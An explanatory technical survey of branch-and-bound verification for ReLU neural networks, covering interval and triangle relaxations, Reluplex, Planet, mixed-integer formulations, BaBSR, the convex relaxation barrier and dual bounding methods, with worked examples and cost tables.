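# Branch-and-bound verification of neural networks: the cost of lower bounds and the attempts to learn them

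## How branch-and-bound proves or disproves a property of a neural network

Neural network verification is the task of mathematically proving or disproving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input from a given region. Testing can expose a mistake but usually cannot rule one out, because it checks a finite sample of inputs and the region usually contains infinitely many. Researchers have applied verification mostly to networks whose mistakes would have serious consequences, such as collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, controllers for vehicles and power grids, and image classifiers that an attacker might fool with tiny changes to a picture.

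Branch-and-bound is the search method inside most of the leading verifiers. It splits a hard problem into easier subproblems, computes for each one a number that the network's output cannot fall below, and discards a subproblem once that number is high enough to prove the property for it. The method dates back to Land and Doig's 1960 work on optimisation with whole-number variables. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that several seemingly unrelated verifiers were all instances of it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with a fast way of bounding outputs on graphics processors.

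### The network and the property

A feed-forward ReLU network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to every entry. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so relu(z) = max(z, 0). If x₀ is the network's input, layer i computes zᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and then xᵢ = relu(zᵢ). The last layer omits the ReLU. The rest of the network is linear apart from the ReLUs.

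A property consists of a region C of inputs and a condition that the output must satisfy throughout C. For an image classifier, C might contain every image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from a given photograph, and the condition is that the correct label still gets the highest score. One benchmark described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets ε to 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. Other properties describe what a network should do in a particular situation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network uses readings about its own aircraft and an approaching one to issue an advisory, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. The paper proves, for example,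 that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Verifiers bring all these conditions into one form. Suppose the condition is that a weighted sum cᵀy of the network's outputs y exceeds a number b. Then it suffices to append one more layer, with weights c and bias −b, and to ask whether the new output is positive. Where several conditions must hold together, the verifier takes the minimum of their outputs; where one of them is enough, it takes the maximum. Neither step leaves the class of ReLU networks, because max(p, q) = relu(p − q) + q, an identity that Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, use for the same purpose. The result is a network f with a single output, and the property becomes the statement

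f(x) ≥ 0 for all x in C.

Verification is a minimisation problem in which only the sign of the minimum matters. If the minimum of f over C is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. If it is positive, the minimum is the margin by which the property holds. A verifier can therefore stop once it has established the sign, without computing the exact minimum.

### Why the exact answer is hard

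Each ReLU is either active, when its input is positive and passes through, or inactive, when its output is 0. Once these phases are fixed for all the ReLUs, the whole network is one linear function plus a constant. Minimising such a function under linear inequalities is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The difficulty is that N ReLUs have up to 2^N activation patterns, or combinations of phases (*Learning to Split*, 2025). An ACAS Xu network is tiny by today's standards, with only five inputs and 300 ReLUs, but 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90.

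Probably no method can remove this difficulty in general. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verification is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their proof had gaps. It used a counterexample as the certificate that one exists, without showing that some counterexample can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired the argument by using the list of ReLU phases as the certificate and finding the input with a linear program. The repair also shows that the hardness comes from the number of ReLUs, because the problem is solvable in polynomial time if that number stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs and linear nodes the network has. However, Sälzer and Lange found that the problem is NP-hard even for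 networks with one hidden layer and one output.

These statements are about the worst case. A verifier may still be able to settle the properties people care about by examining a very small share of the activation patterns, but only if it can rule out many patterns at once.

### Soundness, completeness and the two kinds of bound

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every property. A program that only searches for counterexamples can disprove a property but never prove it. A program that computes one quick guaranteed bound is sound, but it often returns "unknown". Branch-and-bound turns such bounds into a method that is both sound and complete.

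The competition rules reflect how much the field values soundness. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. A verifier whose method is sound on paper can still have bugs in its code. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss, exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN and two other established verifiers. Proofs also assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Below, "sound" refers to the real-number network, as it does in nearly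 all of this literature.

Proofs come from lower bounds on the minimum of f, and counterexamples come from upper bounds. Any input x in C gives an upper bound, because the minimum cannot exceed f(x), and one pass through the network computes f(x). Verifiers use gradient descent to search for inputs where f is low, and if they find one where f is negative, the property is false. A counterexample is easy to check. The organisers of the 2026 competition ran each submitted counterexample through a fixed reference program and required the input to lie exactly inside the allowed region.

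A lower bound is a number that f provably never goes below anywhere in C. Evaluating f at any finite number of inputs cannot establish one, because f might be lower at an input that wasn't tried. The usual method is a convex relaxation, which replaces the set of values the network can produce with a larger, simpler set and minimises over that. Enlarging the set cannot raise the minimum, so the result is always a valid lower bound. If the bound is at least 0, the property holds. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the relaxation may be too loose.

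### Intermediate bounds and the triangle relaxation

A network small enough to work through by hand is

f(x) = relu(2x) − relu(x) + 0.25, with x between −1 and 1.

The network has one input, one hidden layer with two ReLUs, and one output. For x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0 and f(x) = 0.25. For x ≥ 0, f(x) = 2x − x + 0.25 = x + 0.25. The minimum is therefore 0.25, and the property holds. A verifier cannot find the minimum by inspection when a network has thousands of ReLUs.

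Interval arithmetic gives the lower bound that takes the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every quantity in the network, layer by layer. For the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. Here the ReLU inputs 2x and x range over [−2, 2] and [−1, 1], so the ReLU outputs range over [0, 2] and [0, 1], and the bound on f is 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75. This bound is far too low because it assumes that relu(2x) = 0 and relu(x) = 1 at the same time, although the first requires x ≤ 0 and the second requires x = 1.

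The limits on the inputs of the hidden ReLUs, here [−2, 2] and [−1, 1], are called intermediate bounds. Let l and u be the lower and upper limits on the input z of one ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active throughout the region and its output is z. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive and its output is 0. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and a verifier can treat it as linear with no loss of precision. A ReLU with l < 0 < u is unstable, and only unstable ReLUs make verification difficult.

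Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced what is now the standard relaxation for them. Plot the input z horizontally and the output a vertically. Between l and u the ReLU traces a bent line from the point (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this line is the triangle with those three corners, and three inequalities describe it:

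a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation, also called the Planet relaxation after Ehlers' verifier. Replacing every unstable ReLU with a triangle turns the network into a system of linear inequalities, and a linear program finds the smallest output that the system allows.

The triangle's error depends on l and u. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1 this error is 0.5; with l = −0.1 and u = 0.1 it is 0.05. Verifiers therefore tighten intermediate bounds before they bound the final output. Ehlers computes initial bounds with interval arithmetic, builds the linear program, and then uses it to minimise and maximise every hidden value in turn, which narrows the triangles and tightens the linear program. He can repeat the process, solving two linear programs per node in each round.

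In the example both ReLUs are unstable. Write a for the relaxed output of relu(2x) and b for that of relu(x). The triangles are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ 2x, a ≤ x + 1 and b ≥ 0, b ≥ x, b ≤ (x + 1)/2.

To minimise a − b + 0.25, we set a to its lower bound and b to its upper bound. At x = 0 these are 0 and 0.5, which gives −0.25. Moving right from 0, the lower bound of a rises faster than the upper bound of b, and moving left, the upper bound of b falls, so −0.25 is the minimum. This is below the true value by exactly 0.5, the error of the triangle relaxation for relu(x) at zero. Katz and colleagues used a looser relaxation in Reluplex, with a constant upper bound, a ≤ u, instead of a sloping one. On this network it gives −0.75, no better than interval arithmetic.

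The triangle relaxation improves the bound from −0.75 to −0.25, but this still doesn't prove the property. A tighter relaxation could help, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that the tightest possible relaxation of an entire network is no easier to compute than the answer to the original problem. Relaxing ReLUs one at a time is also limited. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such relaxations exactly, and found that this did little to close the gap between the existing lower bounds and the best attacks. Splitting avoids this limit because it removes triangles altogether.

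### The branch-and-bound loop

Splitting an unstable ReLU with input z and output a creates two subproblems, one for each phase. One adds the constraints z ≥ 0 and a = z, and the other adds z ≤ 0 and a = 0. The split ReLU is linear in each subproblem, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. Every input in the original region belongs to at least one subproblem, so proving the property for both proves it for the whole region.

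The loop below follows the pseudocode in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019), in the form that applies when only the sign of the minimum matters.

1. Compute a lower bound for the original problem. If it is at least 0, the property holds. Otherwise put the problem on a list of open subproblems.
2. Pick a subproblem from the list, choose one of its unstable ReLUs, and split it into the two phases.
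3. For each half, update the intermediate bounds and compute a new lower bound. Also evaluate f at one or more inputs from that half.
4. If any of these inputs gives a negative output, stop. The property is false, and the input is the counterexample.
5. Discard each half whose lower bound is at least 0, and each half whose constraints no input can satisfy. Put the others on the list.
6. Return to step 2 until the list is empty. Then the property is true.

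In the example, the first lower bound is −0.25, so the problem goes on the list. Suppose the verifier splits relu(x). In the half with x ≥ 0, the input of the other ReLU, 2x, lies in [0, 2], so that ReLU is also stable. Both are active, f(x) = x + 0.25, and the lower bound is 0.25. In the half with x ≤ 0, both are inactive and f is 0.25 everywhere. Both halves have non-negative bounds, so the list is empty and the property is proved after one split and three lower bounds. The verifier didn't have to check all four combinations of phases separately, because fixing one ReLU also fixed the other. In large networks, this effect saves most of the work when it occurs. If the constant were −0.1 instead of 0.25, evaluating f at x = 0 would give −0.1, and the search would end with a counterexample.

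The loop always ends because each split removes one unstable ReLU from a subproblem, so no chain of splits can be longer than N, the number of unstable ReLUs at the start. When none is left, the linear program describes the network exactly, and if its minimum is still negative, the minimising input is a real counterexample. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes the same end point for modern verifiers. The method is therefore complete even with poor bounds, but the search tree can then grow towards its full size of 2^N leaves, and in practice the verifier hits its time limit long before that.

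Bunel and colleagues distinguish branch-and-bound verifiers by their search strategy, branching rule and bounding method. The search strategy determines which open subproblem comes next. If the property is false, a good order can reach a counterexample early, which is why *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) replaces the usual breadth-first order. The order hardly matters if the property is true, because every subproblem with a negative bound must eventually be split. The branching rule determines which ReLU to split, using a hand-written score or, in some later work, a trained model. The bounding method computes the lower bounds, originally with a linear-programming solver. Many later verifiers use the dual problem instead, where any admissible choice of multipliers already gives a valid bound.

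The choices interact. After a split, a verifier may recompute the intermediate bounds of every layer, which tightens all the remaining triangles but takes a lot of time. Bunel and colleagues found that updating only some of the layers is sometimes enough. With a fast bounding method, a split may not even improve the bounds. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop* that methods which bound each ReLU separately cannot by themselves pass the new constraint z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 on to the rest of the network, and that current verifiers get around this by attaching an extra multiplier to every split.

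### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes instead of splitting ReLUs. The simplest rule halves the box along its longest side. A more careful rule, which Bunel and colleagues call BaBSB, uses a fast formula to estimate, for each input dimension, the lower bounds of the two boxes a split would produce. It then picks the dimension for which the smaller of the two bounds is largest. Input splitting is easy to implement and never produces an empty subproblem. It also tightens the intermediate bounds in every layer, whereas splitting a ReLU deep in the network may not tighten the bounds in earlier layers. In the example above, the two kinds of split coincide because the input of relu(x) is x.

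Splitting inputs becomes impractical when a network has many of them. Halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network once produces 32 boxes. A small colour image in the CIFAR-100 benchmark has 3,072 inputs, and halving each of them once would produce a number of boxes 925 digits long. Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA, another verifier, does both at once. ReLU splitting is the normal choice for image classifiers, and *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification* (Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar, 2021) describes it as more effective for large networks in general.

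Whichever way a verifier splits the problem, it must compute a lower bound for every subproblem, and the quality of the bounds determines how many subproblems there are. The example shows this trade-off on a small scale. The values below compare the triangle relaxation with a verifier that uses only interval arithmetic and halves the input region whenever the bound is negative.

| Region of x | Interval arithmetic | Triangle relaxation | True minimum |
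|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| [−1, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0, 1] | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0, 0.5] | −0.25 | not needed | 0.25 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.25 | not needed | 0.75 |
| [0, 0.25] | 0 | not needed | 0.25 |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.25 | not needed | 0.5 |

Interval arithmetic needs seven bounds where the triangle relaxation needs three, but each interval bound takes only a few additions and multiplications, while each triangle bound requires solving a linear program. On a network with thousands of unstable ReLUs that program is large, and the verifier has to solve one for every subproblem in the tree. Upper bounds take very little computation by comparison, since each is a single evaluation of the network. Jaeckle and colleagues therefore identify the lower bound as the computational bottleneck of branch-and-bound.

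## 2017 to 2020: exact solvers, and why the lower bound became the bottleneck

The first complete verifiers to handle networks with hundreds of ReLUs appeared in 2017. They came from automated reasoning and mathematical optimisation, and their designers did not describe them as branch-and-bound. They all relied on linear programs, and as networks grew, solving those programs began to take most of the running time.

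### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives the variables values that always satisfy the equations between them, but some values may lie outside their allowed ranges. It repairs these one at a time until every value is in range or it can show that no solution exists. Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables, its input z and its output a, and also lets them temporarily violate a = relu(z). It adds the negation of the property to the constraints, so any solution it finds is a counterexample.

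Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes relu(x) + relu(−x). They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0. Reluplex raises the output to 0.5, and to keep the equations true it also raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5 too. The equations then make x 0.5 and the second ReLU's input −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has solved the query without splitting on either ReLU.

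Repairs can also cycle, because fixing one ReLU may break another. Reluplex therefore splits a ReLU after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the ranges of the variables, which sometimes shows that a ReLU is stable. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to make all the others stable.

The Reluplex paper compared the algorithm with general-purpose solvers on eight simple properties of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. Four SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas about numbers, each solved at most two properties. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Harder properties took far longer. One such property is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it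 for 41 of the 45 networks, in about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the algorithm to verify convolutional networks.

### Planet

Ehlers's verifier, Planet, uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, to fix the phases of the ReLUs one at a time. Before each choice, a linear program checks whether any input is compatible with the phases fixed so far, using the triangle relaxation for the remaining ReLUs. If the linear program has no solution, no counterexample has those phases. Planet then looks for a smaller set of those phases that already causes the contradiction and adds a rule to the SAT solver that excludes that combination.

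Ehlers also tested how the triangle relaxation affects other solvers, using 500 verification problems from a small network that predicts collisions between vehicles. Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were too slow to be practical with only the exact constraints. Once he added the triangle inequalities, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most of the problems. The relaxation therefore accounted for much of Planet's advantage over these solvers.

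Planet still reached its limits quickly. On a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, it proved in under two minutes that changing the non-border pixels of one image of a 3 by up to 8% could not make the network classify it as a 4. At 12%, it timed out after four hours. Ehlers had already noticed on the collision problems that Planet spent most of its time solving linear programs.

### Mixed-integer programming

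A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give every unstable ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and describe the ReLU by four inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the first and third inequalities force a = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force a = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. So the two values of δ correspond to the two phases of the ReLU, and a general-purpose solver can find the values by its own branch-and-bound search.

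At each step of that search, the solver lets every undecided δ take any value between 0 and 1 and solves the resulting linear program, which gives the triangle relaxation again. The two upper limits on a are uδ, which rises with δ, and z − l(1 − δ), which falls with δ because l is negative. So a is largest where the two limits meet, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). Its value there is u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper edge of the triangle.

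The inequalities contain l and u, so the verifier must compute intermediate bounds first. Tjeng and colleagues distinguish build time, spent on these bounds, from solve time, spent on the search. Their verifier starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for the ReLUs that interval arithmetic leaves unstable. They switched off individual features of the verifier to measure their effect on one handwritten-digit classifier:

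| Version | Build time per image | Solve time per image | Subproblems per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.91 |
| Linear programs for all bounds, without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.91 |
| Bounds valid for every possible image, not just the allowed region | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 649.63 |

All values are means. The last row excludes the 3,593 seconds spent computing bounds that the verifier could reuse for all images. Even with that time excluded, the looser bounds multiplied the number of subproblems by 340 and the total time by 16.

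With tight bounds, Tjeng and colleagues verified properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs and found minimal adversarial changes 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. For one digit classifier and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. They attribute much of this success to the large share of ReLUs that were stable. That share depends on the network, and Salman and colleagues note that the same method is much slower on ordinarily trained networks than on some trained to be easy to verify.

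### One scheme for all of them

Reluplex and Planet look for a solution to a set of constraints, whereas branch-and-bound computes a minimum. Bunel and colleagues showed in 2017 that the difference is superficial. Suppose a verifier adds the constraint f(x) ≤ 0 to a relaxation and finds that no solution remains. Then the minimum of f over the relaxation is positive, which is the condition for discarding a subproblem. Likewise, when Reluplex repairs every ReLU successfully, it has found an input with a non-positive output, and that is an upper bound. The verifiers then differ only in how they split and how they bound:

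| Verifier | Choice of ReLU to split | Relaxation | Intermediate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | The one with too many repairs | Looser than the triangle, with a ≤ u | Tightened during the search |
| Planet | Left to the SAT solver | Triangle | Linear programs before the search |
| Mixed-integer verifier | Left to the optimisation solver | Triangle | Interval arithmetic and linear programs before the search |

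This view let researchers change one component and keep the others. Bunel and colleagues built reluBaB, which splits ReLUs and uses the triangle relaxation as Planet does, but recomputes all intermediate bounds with linear programs after every split. It solved significantly more of the 188 ACAS Xu properties than Planet. Their best method on these networks was BaBSB, which combines the input-splitting rule described earlier with the same tight bounds. It solved 98.4% of the properties within an hour each, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours. Part of the gap may come from software, since Reluplex and Planet used a free linear-programming solver and the new methods used Gurobi, which may be faster.

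### BaBSR

Solving a linear program for every intermediate bound becomes too slow for image classifiers, so Bunel and colleagues designed BaBSR (branch-and-bound with smart branching on ReLUs). It solves one linear program per subproblem, for the final lower bound, and uses fast formulas for everything else.

The main formula comes from Wong and Kolter, who published it in 2018 for training robust networks. It gives a valid but fairly loose lower bound from a single backward pass through the network. The pass assigns each ReLU a weight λ, which is positive if increasing the ReLU's output would lower f. BaBSR uses the same pass to estimate how much splitting each ReLU would raise the bound. If β is the bias on the ReLU's input, its score is

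| min( uλβ/(u − l), uλβ/(u − l) − λβ ) − ul·max(λ, 0)/(u − l) |.

BaBSR splits the ReLU with the largest score. The first part of the score is the change in the bias term, taken for the less favourable of the two phases. The second part is the error of the triangle relaxation at z = 0, which is −ul/(u − l), multiplied by λ if λ is positive. Splitting the ReLU removes this error.

In the example f(x) = relu(2x) − relu(x) + 0.25, with x between −1 and 1, both hidden biases are 0, so only the second part of the score matters. Increasing relu(2x) raises f, so its λ is −1 and its score is 0. For relu(x), λ is 1 and the score is 0.5. BaBSR therefore splits relu(x), which is enough to prove the property. The triangle for relu(2x) is twice as large, but it doesn't loosen the bound here because only its lower edges affect the minimum.

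The score ignores a split's effect on other ReLUs, so it is only a rough guide. Bunel and colleagues compared BaBSR with MIPplanet, a mixed-integer verifier given the same intermediate bounds. On a digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, BaBSR was much faster on easy properties but slightly worse on the hardest ones. They suspect that the score becomes unreliable after many splits. On a classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR was clearly better throughout. The linear programs there were so slow that the search ended after at most a tenth as many splits, probably before the score became unreliable.

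### Why the lower bound costs so much

The running time of a branch-and-bound verifier is roughly

total time ≈ number of subproblems × time per subproblem.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems but increase the time spent on each. On 20 ACAS Xu properties, Planet spent an average of 0.0015 seconds on each subproblem and reluBaB spent 1.69 seconds, over a thousand times as long. The extra time was worthwhile because reluBaB needed far fewer subproblems.

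Recomputing all intermediate bounds was too slow on larger networks. It requires two linear programs per ReLU, or about 2,450 per subproblem for the classifier with 1,226 ReLUs. The program for the final bound took 0.17 seconds, so solving all of them could take up to seven minutes, although the programs for early layers are smaller. reluBaB solved none of the easy digit-classification properties in a test with a limit of 100 seconds.

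Even a single linear program is large. Base, the smallest of three image classifiers that Jaeckle and colleagues used, has 3,172 ReLUs. Its linear program has over 9,000 variables: one for the input and one for the output of each ReLU, plus 3,072 pixel values. It also has 3,172 equations linking each layer to the one before it, and three inequalities for each unstable ReLU, of which there are typically about 1,300. Jaeckle and colleagues ran the solver on one processor core per property. The program's solution also supplies a promising input at which to evaluate the network for the upper bound.

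Jaeckle and colleagues compared the time to solve one linear program with the time a trained graph neural network takes to choose the next split. The table also gives the linear-program time multiplied by BaBSR's average number of subproblems, and BaBSR's average time per property.

| Network | ReLUs | One linear program | One learned split decision | Subproblems × program time | Average time per property |
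|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3,172 | 1.1 s | 0.02 s | 1,340 × 1.1 s ≈ 1,470 s | 1,588 s |
| Wide | 6,244 | 4.9 s | 0.03 s | 843 × 4.9 s ≈ 4,130 s | 4,137 s |
| Deep | 6,756 | 9.6 s | 0.08 s | 417 × 9.6 s ≈ 4,000 s | 4,016 s |

By this estimate, solving linear programs takes about 93% of the time on Base and almost all of it on the other two. The estimate is rough because the average times cover all properties, including those that ran out of time, while the average numbers of subproblems cover only the properties that every method solved. The match is also suspiciously good. Dividing the average time by the average number of subproblems gives 1.2, 4.9 and 9.6 seconds, so the published program times may come from that division instead of separate measurements.

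A second estimate comes from the training data that Jaeckle and colleagues prepared on Base. They tried about 140 possible splits at a time and solved two linear programs for each, which took roughly 200 seconds, or 0.7 seconds per program. At that speed, 1,340 programs would take about 960 seconds, or 60% of the average time. By either estimate, the linear programs take the most time, while choosing a split with the trained network takes a few hundredths of a second.

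The time needed to solve the programs also grows faster than network size. Wide has about twice as many ReLUs as Base, but its programs take more than four times as long. Deep has only 8% more ReLUs than Wide but two more layers, and its programs take twice as long as Wide's. Bunel and colleagues describe the growth on their digit classifiers as exponential, but measurements on two networks are too few to distinguish exponential from, say, cubic growth.

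They also pointed out that most of this work produces more information than the verifier needs, because branch-and-bound solves a linear program mostly to decide whether to split again, and that depends only on the sign of the minimum. They suggested training a model to imitate that decision, which they thought could make verification faster by orders of magnitude. But a model that only predicts the sign could be wrong, and discarding a subproblem on a wrong prediction would make the verifier unsound. Learned bounds therefore have to be valid whatever the model outputs.

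### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many faster ways to compute lower bounds, most of them from researchers who wanted quick proofs without branching. Some passed linear inequalities through the network layer by layer, and others worked with dual problems. Salman and colleagues showed that these were all versions of one idea, which they call layer-wise convex relaxation. Each method bounds every activation function below by a convex function and above by a concave one, then solves the resulting problem exactly or approximately.

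For ReLUs the tightest such enclosure is the triangle, so none of these methods can give a better bound than the triangle's linear program with the same intermediate bounds. Using a dual problem does not give a better bound either. Salman and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimal value as the relaxed problem. One group of researchers had taken the dual of the original problem, without relaxing the ReLUs first, but Salman and colleagues proved that its best bound also equals the triangle's.

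The fast methods might still have lost a lot by solving the relaxation only approximately. To find out, Salman and colleagues solved it exactly on digit and image classifiers, which took more than 22 CPU-years. They measured the largest ε for which each method could prove that no adversarial example exists. The exact solution proved robustness for only slightly larger ε than Wong and Kolter's fast formula. The smallest ε at which a gradient-based attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest ε the exact solution could prove.

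The true limit lies between the two, so a weak attack could explain part of this gap. Salman and colleagues therefore also used a mixed-integer verifier to compute the exact share of vulnerable test images for some networks, and compared it with the share that each method left unproved. The exact relaxation did not narrow that gap much either, so the relaxation itself caused a large part of it.

The barrier applies to one region at a time, so splitting still gets past it. It does not cover relaxations that constrain several ReLUs together, which later verifiers use. But a branch-and-bound verifier that uses the triangle relaxation would still have to branch even with a perfect solver. On Base, such a solver would reduce the time per subproblem to almost nothing, but BaBSR would still need about 1,340 subproblems because it already solved their linear programs exactly. The time per subproblem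 therefore had more room for improvement. A bounding method that takes a hundredth of the time per subproblem is faster overall even if its looser bounds lead to fifty times as many subproblems.

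## 2018 to 2021: lower bounds from dual variables instead of exact solvers

A verifier can often discard a subproblem using a valid lower bound slightly below the triangle relaxation's minimum, so it doesn't always need to solve the relaxation exactly. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers replaced the linear-programming solver with methods that use duality to compute such bounds directly on graphics processors (GPUs).

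### Weak duality

Suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of an objective over all points that satisfy an equation, and the equation makes the problem hard. One option is to drop the equation and add a penalty to the objective, equal to the amount by which a point violates the equation times a fixed number called the multiplier or dual variable. Points that satisfy the equation have no penalty, so their values stay the same. The new problem also allows points that violate the equation, so its minimum cannot be higher than the original minimum. This fact, called weak duality, holds for every value of the multiplier.

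The choice of multipliers only affects how close the bound gets to the true minimum. With a bad choice, some point that violates the equation has a large negative penalty, and the bound is far too low. The dual function gives the bound for each choice of multipliers, so its maximum is the best bound. If the point is held fixed, the penalised objective is linear in the multipliers. At each choice of multipliers, the dual function is the minimum of these linear functions over all points, so it is concave, and an algorithm that climbs it cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

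A dual algorithm has a valid lower bound after every step, so the verifier can stop it at any time. Stopping a linear-programming solver early is less useful. Some solvers move through points that satisfy the relaxed constraints, and until they finish, the objective may be above the relaxation's minimum and so may not be a valid lower bound. Gurobi's dual simplex method has a different drawback, which is that each iteration takes too long for it to reach a tight bound quickly, as Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*.

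### A dual of the original network

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, attach a multiplier to every equation in the network. They look for the largest violation of a property, so they compute upper bounds. With the signs reversed to give lower bounds, their dual function is

d(μ, λ) = min [ Wₙxₙ₋₁ + bₙ + Σ μₖᵀ(zₖ − Wₖxₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Σ λₖᵀ(xₖ − relu(zₖ)) ].

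Here n is the number of layers, and the sums run over the hidden layers. The minimum is over all inputs x₀ in C and all hidden values within their limits, which are [l, u] for each ReLU input and [relu(l), relu(u)] for each ReLU output.

With the equations gone, nothing ties the variables together, and each one has its own small minimisation:

- Each ReLU output appears with a single coefficient. It takes its lower limit if the coefficient is positive and its upper limit if it is negative.
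- Each ReLU input z appears as μz − λ·relu(z). The graph of this expression is a line with one bend at 0, so its lowest point is at l, 0 or u.
- The network input x₀ appears in a linear function, which is easy to minimise over a box or a ball.

The limits come from the intermediate bounds. Every real input already satisfies these bounds, so they are redundant in the original problem. But *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) explains that adding them tightens the Lagrangian relaxation, in which penalties replace the equations. Without the bounds, the minimum would be minus infinity for most multipliers.

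According to the convex relaxation barrier, this dual's best bound cannot exceed the triangle relaxation's. Dvijotham and colleagues had already proved that the two are equal for ReLU networks. The expression μz − λa is linear in (z, a), so its minimum over the ReLU's bent line is the same as its minimum over the smallest convex set containing that line, which is the triangle.

The approach has two advantages over the earlier dual of Wong and Kolter. It works for any activation function whose one-dimensional problem is solvable, including sigmoids, and its optimisation problem is convex with unconstrained multipliers. Wong and Kolter's dual had constraints, and removing them made the problem non-convex.

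### Two copies of every hidden value

Bunel and colleagues divided the network differently. They used Lagrangian decomposition, also known as variable splitting, which Guignard and Kim had described in 1987. Each hidden vector zₖ has two roles in a network: it is the result of one linear layer and the input to the next set of ReLUs. The method gives each role its own copy, zₖᴬ for the result and zₖᴮ for the input. The constraints then fall into separate blocks:

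- The first block requires x₀ to lie in C and z₁ᴬ to equal W₁x₀ + b₁.
- The block for hidden layer k requires zₖᴮ to lie within its intermediate bounds, the ReLU outputs xₖ to lie in their triangles, and zₖ₊₁ᴬ to equal Wₖ₊₁xₖ + bₖ₊₁.

Only the equations zₖᴬ = zₖᴮ connect the blocks. The method replaces them with penalties, using one multiplier ρ for each hidden unit:

q(ρ) = min [ zₙᴬ + Σ ρₖᵀ(zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ) ].

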